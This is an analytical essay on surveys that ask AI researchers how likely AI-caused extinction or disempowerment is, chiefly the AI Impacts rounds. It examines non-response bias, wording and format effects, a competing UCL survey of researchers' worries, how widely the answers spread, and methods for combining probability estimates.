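If r is the response rate and p is the share of respondents who gave 10 percent or more, the share of everyone invited who would do so lies between rp, if no nonrespondents would, and rp + (1 − r), if all of them would. These bounds are always 1 − r apart, whatever the respondents answered. For the general question in 2023, with a response rate of 15 percent and 47 percent of respondents giving 10 percent or more, the bounds are about 7 and 92 percent. Even a response rate of 26 percent, combined with the 51 percent from 2024, would give bounds of 13 and 87 percent. With that 51 percent, AI Impacts would have needed replies from over 98 percent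 of the people it invited to prove from the bounds alone that a majority of them would give 10 percent or more.

The survey therefore can't strictly prove what most machine learning researchers think. But the same is true of almost every voluntary survey, and the extreme cases are hard to believe. The true share could be 5 percent only if every researcher above the threshold replied and about one in 20 of the others did, which would make the worried researchers about 19 times as likely to reply. The bounds also don't account for sampling error or for people who were never on the list.

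### How much bias would change the result

A more useful calculation assumes a specific amount of bias, with worried researchers (those above the threshold) k times as likely to reply as the rest. If k is 1, there is no bias.

Let t be the true share above the threshold, and let a be the response rate among people below it. People above the threshold then reply at the rate ka. Out of everyone invited, a share of kat replies and is above the threshold, while a share of a(1 − t) replies and is below it. The share that appears in the survey results is

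p = kt / (kt + 1 − t).

The rate a cancels out, so the calculation works for any overall response rate. Solving for t gives

t = p / (p + k(1 − p)).

In effect, the formula weights each reply from above the threshold by 1/k. For the 2024 result, p is 0.51. If k is 2, the true share is 0.51 / (0.51 + 2 × 0.49), or 34 percent. If k is 3, it is 0.51 / (0.51 + 3 × 0.49), or 26 percent. With an overall response rate of 10 percent, k = 2 means that about 15 percent of the worried researchers and about 7 percent of the others replied. For k = 3, the rates are about 20 and 7 percent.

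Worried researchers could instead have been less likely to reply. If they replied half as often as the rest, k would be 0.5 and the true share would be 68 percent. The next table applies the formula to this result and two others.

| Survey result | k = 0.5 | k = 1 (as reported) | k = 2 | k = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023: at least 5% for an "extremely bad" outcome | 73% | 58% | 41% | 32% |
| 2024: at least 10% for extinction or disempowerment | 68% | 51% | 34% | 26% |
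| 2024: at least 25% for extinction or disempowerment | 41% | 26% | 15% | 10% |

The true value of k may differ from row to row, because people who put the risk at 25 percent may be keener to take part than people who put it at 5 percent.

Claims about majorities are the easiest to overturn. If a share p of respondents hold a view, and people who hold it were k times as likely to reply as the others, they are a minority of the full list once k is larger than p / (1 − p). For the 2024 result, this threshold is 0.51 / 0.49, or about 1.04. If researchers who gave 10 percent or more were just 5 percent more likely to reply than the others, they make up less than half of the list, and the true median is below 10 percent. For the 58 percent in 2023, the threshold is about 1.4. The claim that a substantial minority of researchers see a serious risk is much safer. Even if k were 3, about a quarter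 of the list would put the chance of extinction or disempowerment at 10 percent or more.

### The evidence on who replied

Nobody can measure k directly, because that would require the opinions of people who did not answer. AI Impacts has looked for indirect signs of bias, and most of its evidence concerns the 2023 round. According to the AI Impacts blog, Grace wrote the FAQ discussing this evidence in October 2025, almost a year before the 2024 results appeared.

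The 2023 e-mail invitation did not mention risk, so most researchers could not have known when deciding whether to respond that questions about extinction would follow. Strong feelings about extinction are therefore less likely to have caused a large bias in who responded. Interest in the future of AI, which the invitation did mention, could still have caused bias. Grace and colleagues found that people who had thought more about the social effects of very advanced AI gave somewhat higher estimates of risk. If such people also reply more often, worried researchers will be over-represented.

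Some recipients may also recognise Grace's name, or the organisations behind the survey, and guess what it is about. In 2022 Grace sent invitations with different combinations of affiliations and logos, including those of Oxford, AI Impacts and Soares's Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which is known for its warnings about AI. Every combination of logos had a response rate of 8 to 9 percent before reminders. She admits that this was not a careful experiment, as she was also changing other parts of the invitation and trying to raise the response rate. The similar rates suggest that the logos are unlikely to have had a large effect on how many people responded, but they don't show whether different logos attracted people with different opinions.

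Grace also points out that AI Impacts was almost unknown in 2016, when the median probability given to an "extremely bad" outcome was already 5 percent. This is good evidence that the group's reputation did not produce that figure. This evidence is less helpful for the 2024 round, because many recipients had probably heard of the survey or received an earlier invitation. Many news outlets had covered the survey in January 2024, and AI Impacts recruited from the same six venues again.

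Payment should help to bring in researchers who have no interest in extinction risk or who dismiss it. AI Impacts found that paying respondents increased participation. But $50 probably means more to a doctoral student than to a well-paid engineer, so the payment may reduce the bias toward interested researchers while adding a bias toward lower-paid ones. It also doesn't reveal how the people who still refused would have answered.

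People who follow the survey link can look at the questions before deciding whether to take part. According to AI Impacts, about 15 percent of those who do so leave without answering any. They can see at most three pages, and only the third mentions human extinction, so their leaving can bias the results only to a limited extent. If all of them would have given an "extremely bad" outcome less than a 5 percent chance, the 2023 share giving it at least 5 percent would fall from 58 to 49 percent. The same figures imply that only around 3,300 of the roughly 20,000 people invited looked at a question. Most of those who did not reply had therefore not seen a question about extinction and could not have been reacting to one.

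In 2023, 95 percent of the people who started the survey finished it. Grace calculates that the medians would still be 5 percent in the worst case, in which the least worried 5 percent left early and another 5 percent of the least worried skipped the later extinction question. This rules out drop-outs as an explanation for the 2023 median. The case is weaker for 2022, when only 536 of 738 respondents, or 73 percent, finished. Grace also argues that if the topic had put many people off in advance, more of them would have quit when they reached it in the survey. That is reasonable, but people who have already spent ten minutes on a questionnaire have a reason to finish it that people deciding whether to start do not.

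For the 2023 round, AI Impacts also looked up basic information about many people who had not replied. Most groups had similar response rates, with two clear exceptions. Women replied at about 66 percent of the average rate, and they tended to expect less extreme outcomes, both good and bad. People who had studied as undergraduates in Asia replied at 84 percent of the average rate, and their median estimates of extinction or disempowerment were higher than others'. Correcting for women's lower response rate would probably reduce the overall estimate of risk, while correcting for that of Asian-educated researchers would raise it.

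Neither correction would be large. Women were about 10 percent of the people on the list but about 7 percent of the respondents. Even if the share giving 10 percent or more were 30 percentage points lower among women than among men, a very large gap, reweighting the responses to match the list would change the total by about one point. But the bias that matters may be within these groups. Comparing men with women would not reveal whether worried men replied more often than unworried men.

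Grace thinks that AI safety researchers are probably more likely than others to take part, and reports that a few wrote to make sure colleagues had received an invitation. But they alone can't account for the majority who gave an "extremely bad" outcome at least a 5 percent chance in 2023. Only 10.3 percent of respondents said they had given "a great deal" of thought to the social effects of machines smarter than humans, and nearly all safety researchers would presumably choose that answer. Even if all of these respondents were safety researchers and all belonged to that majority, 53 percent of the remaining respondents would still have given that outcome at least a 5 percent chance.

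AI Impacts' strongest evidence comes from respondents at the opposite end of the same scale, who said in 2023 that they had thought "very little" or "a little" about the subject. In the survey, these answers meant having discussed it a few times at most. These respondents are unlikely to have spent 15 minutes on a questionnaire because they were anxious about extinction, yet their median answer to the extinction-or-disempowerment questions was 5 percent, the same as for the whole sample.

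This rules out committed activists as the source of the 5 percent median, but it doesn't show that people who didn't reply would have given the same answers as those who did. Researchers who have hardly thought about the subject may reply if they find it intriguing and delete the e-mail if they find it silly. A moderate bias also may not change the median, because many people give exactly the same round number. On the "extremely bad" question, 58 percent of all respondents gave 5 percent or more and 38 percent gave 10 percent or more. The first share could fall by almost eight percentage points and the median would still be 5. Two groups can therefore have the same median and still differ noticeably. The check also doesn't apply to the 10 percent median of 2024, because it used the previous year's answers.

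Some researchers refuse to take part for reasons connected with their opinions. In 2024, AI Impacts gave people who did not want to participate a link where they could say why. Only 12 responded, and two of them feared consequences of this kind of research, such as support for slowing AI down, or attention to long-term risks at the expense of systemic problems. Twelve answers are far too few for an estimate, but Grace suggests that such objections might account for around 10 percent of non-respondents, and considers even that unlikely. With a response rate of 10 percent, this would be 9 percent of everyone invited. If all of these objectors put the risk below 10 percent, and the other non-respondents held the same views as the respondents, the true share who put it at 10 percent or more in 2024 would be 46 percent instead of 51.

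Comparing surveys with different response rates does not clearly show whether surveys with fewer replies attract a more worried group. Grace and colleagues mention a 2019 survey of NeurIPS and ICML authors that had a response rate of about 20 percent, higher than AI Impacts achieved in 2022 or later. The 2019 survey's median for an "extremely bad" outcome was 2 percent, as one would expect if they do. However, AI Impacts' first round also had a higher response rate than its 2023 round, and that first round's median was 5 percent.

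The difference in response rates between men and women gives a rough sense of scale for k. Based on the figures above, men were about 1.6 times as likely to reply as women, the largest difference between groups that AI Impacts describes. A k of 3 seems unlikely, because opinions about extinction would have to affect participation far more strongly than that, even though most people who did not reply had never seen the questions. If k were 1.6, 39 percent of the people on the list would have given 10 percent or more in 2024. A sensible guess is between 39 and 51 percent, although the data do not rule out a lower figure, or a higher one if the busiest and most worried researchers are the least likely to answer.

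AI Impacts could narrow this range with an experiment that Grace proposes, offering much more than $50 to a randomly chosen part of the list. If the higher payment brings in many more people and their estimates are lower, the usual sample is probably more worried than the list as a whole. If the estimates stay the same, there is much less reason to suspect that the people who never reply hold different views.

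## How the wording of the question moved the answers

The effect of wording is much easier to measure than non-response bias. Because AI Impacts assigns the versions of a question at random, any difference between the groups' answers must come from the wording or from chance.

### The four questions about disaster

The "extremely bad" question assumes that high-level machine intelligence will exist and concerns its impact "in the long run". At the end of the survey, each person gets one of three versions of the extinction-or-disempowerment question. All three name the same outcome but differ in the cause or the deadline:

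- In the general version, "future AI advances" cause the outcome.
- In the control version, the cause is "human inability to control future advanced AI systems".
- The 100-year version repeats the general one and adds "within the next 100 years".

AI Impacts introduced the 100-year version in 2023. That year, about half of the respondents got the general version and about a quarter got each of the other two. The results for 2022 and 2023 in the table come from Grace and colleagues. The 2024 figures come from Portfolio and SMARTmania and combine all three versions.

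| Question | Year | Answers | Median | Mean | Gave 10% or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Extremely bad" outcome | 2022 | 559 | 5% | 14% | 48% |
| "Extremely bad" outcome | 2023 | 2,704 | 5% | 9% | 38% |
| General version | 2022 | 149 | 5% | 15.7% | under 50% |
| General version | 2023 | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
| Control version | 2022 | 162 | 10% | 20.5% | 50% |
| Control version | 2023 | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |
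| 100-year version | 2023 | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 41% |
| All three versions | 2024 | 1,489 | 10% | 18.2% | 51% |

AI Impacts concludes that the result does not depend on the exact wording, because all four questions had a median of 5 or 10 percent in 2023. The means differed more. Nearly everyone answered the "extremely bad" question first and one of the other three later, and the mean was 9 percent for the first answer and about 17 percent for the second, even though largely the same people gave both.

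Logically, the second answer should usually be lower. A researcher might see an 80 percent chance that high-level machine intelligence will ever exist, and a 10 percent chance of an extremely bad outcome if it does. If weaker AI cannot cause such an outcome, her overall probability is 80 percent of 10 percent, or 8 percent. Her second answer should exceed 10 percent only if she sees a substantial danger from weaker AI.

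The format probably explains part of the gap. People who divide 100 percent among five outcomes must consider the good ones, whereas a single question about disaster doesn't prompt them to think about other outcomes. Some respondents may also have counted a permanent loss of human power as merely "bad" in the first question. In a comment on the LessWrong post *AI Impacts Survey December 2023 Edition*, one reader suggested that some people may even think severe disempowerment is good. The reader later realized they had misread which questions were being discussed, but the idea fits the two questions compared here.

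Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part after reading the questions. He objected to the assumption in the "extremely bad" question, telling Scientific American that not every researcher expects high-level machine intelligence, and that almost any answer to such questions could support an alarming conclusion. A respondent who thinks such machines are impossible has no good way to answer. But this question had the lowest mean of the four in 2023, so the assumption is unlikely to have inflated the figures.

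### Why the narrower question drew higher answers

The general version covers every way AI could cause a disaster, including loss of control and, for example, a group that deliberately uses AI to build a deadly virus:

P(general) = P(loss of control) + P(other causes only).

Loss of control is one way AI could cause a disaster, so the probability of an AI disaster of any kind can't be lower than the probability of one through loss of control. A researcher who gives 6 percent to loss of control and 3 percent to other AI-related causes should answer 6 percent to the control version of the question and 9 percent to the general version. Yet in both 2022 and 2023, the median answer was 10 percent for the control version and 5 percent for the general version.

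Each respondent saw only one version of the question, so none contradicted themselves. But the two groups should have held almost the same beliefs, and their answers should therefore have been consistent with each other.

Chance is an unlikely explanation. The 2023 means differ by 3.2 percentage points. The standard error of this difference, which indicates how much it would typically vary by chance, follows from the number of answers and the standard deviations that Grace and colleagues report, 26 and 23 points:

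√(26²/661 + 23²/1,321) ≈ 1.2 points.

The difference is about 2.7 standard errors, and chance alone would produce a difference that large in fewer than one in a hundred surveys. The 2022 means differed by 4.8 points in the same direction, although the groups were much smaller.

The medians make the effect look bigger than it was. In 2023, the median answer to the control version was double the median for the general version, but the share of respondents who answered 10 percent or more was only four percentage points higher, at 51 percent compared with 47 percent.

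The most likely cause is the conjunction fallacy. People often judge a specific story to be more probable than a general statement that includes it, because the story is easier to imagine. "Human inability to control" AI suggests how a disaster might happen, while "future AI advances" leaves respondents to think of a cause themselves. Tim van Erven, a machine learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, regretted taking part in the 2023 survey. He complained to Scientific American that the survey encouraged speculation about extinction "without specifying by which mechanism" it would occur. His complaint is fair, but the question about control comes closest to naming a mechanism, and it produced higher estimates.

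Respondents may also have misread the control version. Someone reading quickly could take it to mean "if people cannot control advanced AI, how likely is a disaster?" A higher answer to that question would be reasonable. AI Impacts tests new questions by having people think aloud as they answer, and such interviews could show how common this misreading is.

The anomaly weakens AI Impacts' argument that if some groups give at least 5 percent to a narrower risk, the whole sample must give at least 5 percent to the general one. That would follow if people's answers always obeyed the rules of probability, but the answers to the control version show that they don't. The 2023 median of 5 percent doesn't depend on this argument, because the 1,321 people who got the general version gave that median by themselves. The share who gave 10 percent or more in 2023 was 47 percent both for the general version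 and for all three versions combined, because the higher answers to the control version offset the lower ones to the 100-year version.

The 100-year version did have a lower mean than the general version, as logic requires. Its mean was 14.4 percent, about nine tenths of the general version's. Taken literally, this implies that respondents expect most of the danger within a century. The LessWrong reader also thought it far-fetched that much of the risk lies more than 100 years away. However, the difference between the two means is small enough to be chance, and some respondents may have ignored the deadline.

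### What one number for two outcomes hides

The survey asks for one probability covering both extinction and disempowerment, though billions of people could survive disempowerment. Two researchers who each answer 10 percent may therefore disagree about how likely extinction is. One may give 9 percent to extinction and 1 percent to disempowerment, and the other the reverse.

Literal extinction is also much harder to bring about than the collapse of civilisation, as *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out. People live all over the world, and some communities depend far less than others on power grids, trade and governments. If a process destroyed global institutions, some further mechanism would have to kill everyone who survived. A researcher could therefore think a permanent catastrophe fairly likely but extinction very unlikely.

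In AI Impacts' FAQ, Grace explains that the team chose the broader wording because it is interested in any future that would effectively end humanity. She sees some evidence that literal extinction accounts for only a small share of the probability. Several respondents mentioned other outcomes in written comments, and in her experience AI researchers often worry more about those. She also warns that shortening the result to "risk of extinction" can mislead. The word "extinction" may make people think of an engineered plague, while "disempowerment" may suggest companies and governments gradually handing decisions to machines, a danger that would call for different precautions.

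Grace and colleagues try to infer the mixture of extinction and disempowerment behind the answers by comparing questions. The median answer about "extremely bad" outcomes was close to the median answer about extinction or disempowerment, and they suggest that respondents may mostly have had the same disasters in mind. This is weak evidence, because two different sets of disasters can have the same median probability, and the means were not close. Asking for separate probabilities of extinction and disempowerment would settle the matter and add only one question to the survey.

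### How far wording moved the dates

In the same surveys, wording has had a much larger effect on forecasts of when AI will overtake people. AI Impacts asks some respondents when machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, which it calls high-level machine intelligence. It asks others the same question about every occupation, which it calls full automation of labour. The two dates should be close together, because a job consists of tasks, and machines that can do everything a surgeon does can also do the surgeon's job.

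| Answers collected | 50% chance of doing every task | 50% chance of doing every occupation | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

Each date comes from a combined forecast. Respondents give three pairs of a year and a probability, and the surveyors fit a smooth curve to each person's three points and average the curves. For people answering at the end of 2024, the date for tasks was 18 years away and the date for occupations was 74 years away.

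Grace and colleagues do not know why the gap is so large. Before the question about all occupations, respondents estimate when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and name a job they expect to be among the last automated. Thinking about particular jobs may make full automation seem harder. Only the question about tasks tells respondents to assume that science continues without major disruption. Some people may also have estimated when employers will replace workers, although both questions specify feasibility rather than adoption.

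The later date may be the better forecast if thinking about real jobs made respondents more careful, but the earlier date is closer to what the surveyors wanted to know if respondents confused feasibility with adoption. A writer who reports only that "experts expect machines to outperform humans by 2042" is assuming one of these explanations, perhaps unknowingly.

A change in format alone also shifted the dates. Half of the respondents receive probabilities and fill in the years, such as the year by which they see a 50 percent chance of high-level machine intelligence. The other half receive a number of years and fill in the probability. In 2023, respondents using the first format put high-level machine intelligence 17 years away, while those using the second put it 34 years away. Grace and colleagues had seen the same pattern in earlier rounds. They don't know which format is more accurate,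 so they give both equal weight.

AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* also combines the questions about tasks and occupations. In the summary it recommends, the median expert sees a 20 percent chance of full automation by 2048 and an 80 percent chance by 2103. Giving two dates hides less of the disagreement between the two questions than giving one would, but it can't resolve that disagreement.

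Some changes in wording had little effect. In 2023, AI Impacts tested a new version of its question about how much priority society should give AI safety research. The new version's definition of such research included work on bias in AI models, which might have drawn support from people who care more about fairness than about extinction. Among 1,329 respondents, the two versions produced almost the same answers. This may be because people find it easier to say whether they want more of something than to estimate the date or probability of an unprecedented event.

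The answers to the three versions of the extinction-or-disempowerment question differed little compared with how much the dates differed. But only the cause and the deadline vary between these versions, and all three ask for a percentage.

### Percentages and odds

In a 2023 study better known for its forecasting tournament on threats to humanity, Ezra Karger and colleagues at the Forecasting Research Institute asked college graduates to estimate the risk of extinction. In one version, people first read examples of rare events, such as the 1-in-300,000 chance of dying from a lightning strike, and then gave their estimates as odds of "1 in X" instead of percentages. Their estimates were nearly six orders of magnitude lower than those given as percentages without the examples.

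Six orders of magnitude is a factor of a million, enough to turn 5 percent into 1 in 20 million. A commenter on *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, the forum post that introduced the study, called this very strong evidence of anchoring, the tendency to stay close to numbers one has just seen. The commenter added that asking for a percentage anchors people too, by steering them towards answers between 1 and 99, and wondered whether experts and experienced forecasters would show the same effect.

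The experiment changed two things at once, so the result can't show whether the odds format or the examples mattered more. Lightning is also an odd comparison for the risk from AI, because statisticians can estimate its risk from past deaths, which they can't do for human extinction. Someone who has just read "1 in 300,000" may also take it as a hint about the kind of answer the experimenters expect.

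In AI Impacts' FAQ, Grace doubts that AI researchers mean a tiny number when they write 5 percent. She argues that if they believed the chance was 0.0001 percent and wanted to enter a whole number, they would choose 0 or 1. This is a good reply to the idea that people round a tiny number up, but researchers with no number in mind could easily choose 5 because it looks reasonable on a scale from 0 to 100.

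Grace also points to the many people who gave higher answers. It would be strange if a researcher who wrote 50 percent had also meant something minuscule, or if only the answers near 5 percent were mistaken. This makes a millionfold error among AI researchers very hard to believe. But a much smaller effect could change the headline result. In 2023, 58 percent of respondents gave an "extremely bad" outcome a chance of 5 percent or more. If about one in seven of them had answered below 5 percent in the odds format, the median would have dropped below 5 percent. The 2024 median of 10 percent would have dropped if about one in 50 of those who answered 10 percent or more had instead answered below 10 percent.

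She also argues that if comparing AI with other rare dangers lowered people's estimates, those who had given the subject a lot of thought should have lower estimates by now, yet theirs are similar or somewhat higher. But they may have thought about the subject because they were already worried, and they have probably discussed the risk in percentages all along. Comparing them with less interested colleagues can't show how the same people would answer in a different format.

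Grace knows of only one study that has found this striking result, and she is right to be cautious about it. She is also right that the lower estimates aren't necessarily more reliable. In their preprint, Grace and colleagues accept that AI researchers might show a similar effect to some degree, although expertise and training in mathematics might reduce it.

In its next survey, AI Impacts could test how the wording affects the answers by randomly dividing respondents into four groups that answer in percentages or in odds, with or without examples of rare events. It already assigns formats at random for the questions about dates. Until someone runs such a test, the surveys are good evidence that many researchers take the risk of extinction seriously, but weak evidence that they would put the probability at 5 percent rather than 1 percent.

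### Asking about worries instead of probabilities

O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) avoided the problem in *What are AI researchers worried about?* by not asking for probabilities. Their team at University College London collected the names of people who had posted papers in four AI-related categories of a preprint archive between January 2020 and February 2024. In June and July 2024, they e-mailed 99,516 of these people, chosen at random. They analysed 4,260 responses from people in more than 90 countries, about three quarters of whom worked at universities or research organisations.

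The survey included an open question, "What one thing most worries you about AI?", which 3,718 people answered. The team sorted the answers by hand into 51 categories, with up to three categories per answer. The most common worries were malicious use (10.6 percent), misuse (9.9 percent), misinformation (8.8 percent) and the impact on jobs (7.1 percent). Only 3.4 percent named existential risk.

O'Donovan and colleagues think that asking for probabilities gives a false picture of the field, because it implies that researchers have special access to the future and hides the uncertainty and variety of opinion that are normal in science. They add that people who see the problem differently cannot express their view by answering a question about extinction, and note that AI Impacts focuses on existential risk. The large effects of wording support part of this criticism. A precise answer to a question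 about an unprecedented event can suggest more knowledge than the respondent has.

But an open question records only what comes to mind first, not how likely people think it is. A researcher who puts the risk of extinction at 20 percent and one who puts it at zero may both write "misinformation". The AI Impacts data include each person's own estimate, so they record how much researchers differ, even if a median doesn't show it.

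The 3 percent also depends on how the UCL team sorted the answers. Karanam, the main person sorting them, acknowledges in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that this required subjective judgement. "Alignment and control" and "disempowerment" were separate categories, with 4 percent and 1 percent of answers. Together with existential risk, they could account for up to 8.4 percent of answers, which would be the fourth most common worry. That is an upper limit because some answers may belong to several categories and a worry about control need not involve a global catastrophe. Still, a comparison with AI Impacts' question, which includes disempowerment, should take these categories into account.

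Karanam answers the question in her title by writing that the survey "suggests not". Her data support a narrower claim, that extinction is rarely what AI researchers worry about most.

AI Impacts has in turn criticised the UCL survey for its response rate, which AI Impacts puts at 4 percent. In the FAQ, AI Impacts also objects that the UCL team was not transparent about how it chose whom to survey, apparently excluded 20 percent of completed questionnaires, and did not report attempts to reduce or measure non-response bias.

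The difference depends partly on how the response rate is defined. O'Donovan and colleagues report 7.6 percent, dividing the number of people who started the survey (7,595) by the number invited. The 4,260 responses they analysed make up 4.3 percent of invitations, which is probably where the 4 percent comes from. The fairest comparison may be the share who finished, and there the UCL survey still does clearly worse, at 5.3 percent against about 14 percent for AI Impacts. The UCL survey offered no payment and sent two reminders, and O'Donovan and colleagues accept that people interested in such questions were probably more likely to respond.

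The other objections are now weaker. AI Impacts published its criticism before the 2026 paper, which describes in detail how the team found and selected people. According to the paper, the team kept only completed questionnaires from people who had ticked a consent box, which may account for the missing 20 percent. The broader sampling frame includes social scientists and people who apply AI in other fields, so the survey covers a different population from the researchers who published at six leading venues, and that difference is not simply a flaw.

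### How a 5 percent risk can rank low among worries

A researcher who gives extinction a 5 percent chance can still worry more about something else, because worry also depends on how soon a harm seems likely to come and whether it is already happening. Someone may be almost certain that AI will spread false information this year, but expect extinction, if it comes at all, at some unknown date.

AI Impacts' own respondents showed the same pattern. In the 2024 survey, according to Portfolio, 83 percent said the spread of false information warranted substantial or extreme concern over the next thirty years, compared with 46 percent for powerful AI with badly chosen goals. Yet the median answer to the extinction-or-disempowerment question was 10 percent. The two surveys therefore differ mostly because they asked different questions, although they also reached different people.

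Researchers can be optimistic about AI and still be concerned about extinction. In the UCL survey, 87 percent thought the benefits of AI outweigh or equal the risks. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, 68 percent thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, but almost half of them put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 5 percent or more.

Even so, the two results are somewhat hard to reconcile. A 5 percent chance of killing eight billion people corresponds to 400 million expected deaths, far more than most of the harms at the top of the UCL list could cause. If researchers firmly believed in such a risk and judged dangers by expected deaths, more than 3 percent of them would presumably name it first. Most people don't decide what to worry about by multiplying probabilities by deaths, and many respondents may have been thinking of disempowerment rather than death. But some may also have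 written 5 percent without holding a belief that affects how they think about their field.

### Agreeing with a statement

Surveyors can also present a statement and count how many people agree. Julian Michael and colleagues did this in their 2022 survey of language-processing researchers, in which 36 percent agreed that an AI catastrophe on the scale of nuclear war was plausible. This format avoids false precision, and because it produces a share of people, readers are less likely to mistake the result for a probability.

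The statement that 36 percent agreed with is hard to interpret because of the word "plausibly". One researcher may call a 1 percent chance plausible while another reserves the word for 20 percent, so two people with identical beliefs can give opposite answers. The 36 percent therefore can't be converted into an estimate of risk. It is close to the 41 percent who gave 10 percent or more in AI Impacts' 100-year version, but the two surveys reached different groups and asked about different outcomes. A catastrophe on the scale of nuclear war could leave most of humanity alive and in control, so the statement was easier to accept than one about extinction or disempowerment.

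The answer options also matter. O'Donovan and colleagues asked whether artificial general intelligence, a term they deliberately left undefined, is inevitable. Fifty-one percent agreed, 24 percent disagreed and 25 percent chose neither. Without the neutral option, the share in agreement could have been anywhere from 51 to 76 percent. The published result of the language-processing survey has no neutral group. It counts 64 percent as disagreeing with the statement about catastrophe and the rest as agreeing, so it doesn't show how many respondents were unsure.

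## How far the answers spread

A median of 5 or 10 percent gives no hint of how closely the respondents agreed with one another. Imagine two groups of 100 researchers. In the unanimous group, everyone gives AI a 5 percent chance of causing extinction or disempowerment. In the split group, 49 people answer 0, two answer 5 and 49 answer 50. If one ranks the split group's answers, the two fives take the 50th and 51st places, so the median is 5 percent in both groups. The means are far apart:

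- unanimous group: (100 × 5) / 100 = 5 percent
- split group: (49 × 0 + 2 × 5 + 49 × 50) / 100 = 24.6 percent

Only the unanimous group agrees about the risk. In the split group, nearly half think the catastrophe is impossible and nearly half think it is as likely as not. Only two people's estimates match the median, and nobody's matches the mean.

One more statistic can tell the groups apart, such as the share of people who answered 10 percent or more, which is zero in the unanimous group and 49 percent in the split group. The standard deviation, which measures how far answers typically lie from the mean, also differs, at 0 in the unanimous group and about 25 percentage points in the split one. On the general version of the extinction-or-disempowerment question in 2023, 47 percent of researchers answered 10 percent or more, and the standard deviation was 23 points. By both measures, the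 researchers were almost as far apart as the imaginary people in the split group, although many researchers gave answers between the extremes.

Language models' answers have the same median as the researchers' but vary much less. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* reports a median answer of 10 percent across models, the same as the researchers' median in 2024. But the middle 90 percent of the models' answers ran only from 3.5 to 15.8 percent, while the middle half of the researchers' answers ran from 1 to 25 percent. Julian Kauk, who wrote the paper, warns that AI systems may convey a consensus that doesn't exist among people. Someone who asks a chatbot about the risk may well get a number close to the researchers' median without learning how much the researchers disagree.

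### The distributions behind the medians

The table shows how the answers were spread around the median in the last three rounds. The figures for 2022 and 2023 come mostly from Grace and colleagues, who have put their anonymised data online. Those for 2024 come from Portfolio, except the lower quartile, which is from Hanania's essay on trusting experts.

| Question | Answers | Lower end | Median | Upper end |
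|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Extremely bad" outcome, 2022 | 559 | about 25% answered 0 | 5% | 48% answered 10% or more |
| "Extremely bad" outcome, 2023 | 2,704 | 42% answered less than 5% | 5% | 38% answered 10% or more |
| General version, 2023 | 1,321 | at least 5% answered 0 | 5% | 47% answered 10% or more, about 5% answered 70% or more |
| All three versions, 2024 | 1,489 | lower quartile 1% | 10% | 51% answered 10% or more, 26% answered 25% or more |

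In 2022, about 27 percent of respondents put the chance of an extremely bad outcome above 0 and below 10 percent. The rest either ruled it out or put it at 10 percent or more, at least twice the median. A year later, answers to the general version of the question ranged from 0 to 100 percent. Around 66 people, one in 20, put the chance of extinction or disempowerment at 70 percent or more, and at least as many put it at zero.

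The median can also stay the same when opinions change. On the "extremely bad" question, it was 5 percent in both 2022 and 2023, but the mean fell from 14 to 9 percent and the share of respondents answering 10 percent or more fell by ten percentage points.

### Optimists who see a risk of disaster

Disagreement between researchers is different from the uncertainty each of them feels. Researchers who all give a catastrophe the same probability agree completely, but each can still be unsure whether it will happen. Many survey respondents were uncertain in this way. When they divided 100 percent among five outcomes in 2023, 64 percent of them gave some probability to both the best and the worst.

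Grace and colleagues call the 68 percent of respondents who thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones "net optimists". Of these, 48 percent still gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5 percent chance, and 59 percent of the net pessimists gave an extremely good outcome at least a 5 percent chance.

A researcher who answers 30, 30, 20, 15 and 5 percent, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad", is a net optimist who still gives the worst outcome a 5 percent chance. Net optimists who gave that outcome at least 5 percent made up about 33 percent of all respondents (48 percent of 68 percent). They were more than half of the widely reported 58 percent of respondents who gave it at least 5 percent. Worried and optimistic researchers therefore overlap too much to be treated as opposing camps.

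### Three ways to combine the answers

Anyone who wants a single number for the whole group has to choose a rule for combining the answers, and each rule depends on an assumption about what the answers mean.

The mean weights every percentage point equally, so changing one answer from 50 to 60 percent moves it ten times as far as changing one from 1 percent to 0. It is the probability that someone should hold after deciding to pick one respondent at random and believe that person's answer. The difference between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in a million hardly affects the mean, so answers of zero cause no difficulty.

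The median is the middle answer, so everyone above it could switch to 100 percent, and everyone below it to 0, without changing it. This protects the median against typing errors and wild guesses, but it also means that if the median is 5 percent, an answer of 0 affects it no more than an answer of 4.

A third method, popular among forecasters, is the geometric mean of odds. One first converts each probability p into odds, o = p / (1 − p), so that 20 percent becomes 0.2 / 0.8, or 1 to 4. The next step is to multiply the odds of all n people and take the nth root:

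G = (o₁ × o₂ × … × oₙ)^(1/n).

If G is the geometric mean of the researchers' odds, the combined probability is G / (1 + G). For five researchers who answer 1, 4, 5, 20 and 50 percent, the odds are 1/99, 1/24, 1/19, 1/4 and 1. Their product is 1/180,576, and its fifth root, G, is about 1/11.3. The combined probability is therefore 8.2 percent, which is between the median answer of 5 percent and the mean of 16 percent.

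This method counts a move from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 about as much as a move from 1 in 11 to 1 in 2, because both multiply the odds by about ten. An advantage is that if everyone learned something that doubled their odds, the combined odds would double too, which is not generally true of the mean. But the method gives a lot of weight to the exact size of very small answers, and a researcher who writes 1 percent may not have thought about whether 0.1 percent would be more accurate.

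Answers of zero are a worse problem. Their odds are 0, so a single one makes the whole product 0, whatever the other answers are. An answer of 100 percent has infinite odds, and if both extremes occur, the formula gives no result. Both occurred in 2023, so an analyst would first have to drop or change some of the answers. The split group shows how much that decision can change the result.

| What the analyst does with the 49 zeros | Median | Mean | Geometric mean of odds |
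|---|---|---|---|
| keeps them | 5% | 24.6% | 0% |
| changes them to 1 in a million | 5% | 24.6% | 0.1% |
| changes them to 1 in 1,000 | 5% | 24.6% | 3.1% |
| changes them to 1 in 100 | 5% | 25.1% | 9.0% |
| leaves them out | 50% | 48.2% | 47.1% |

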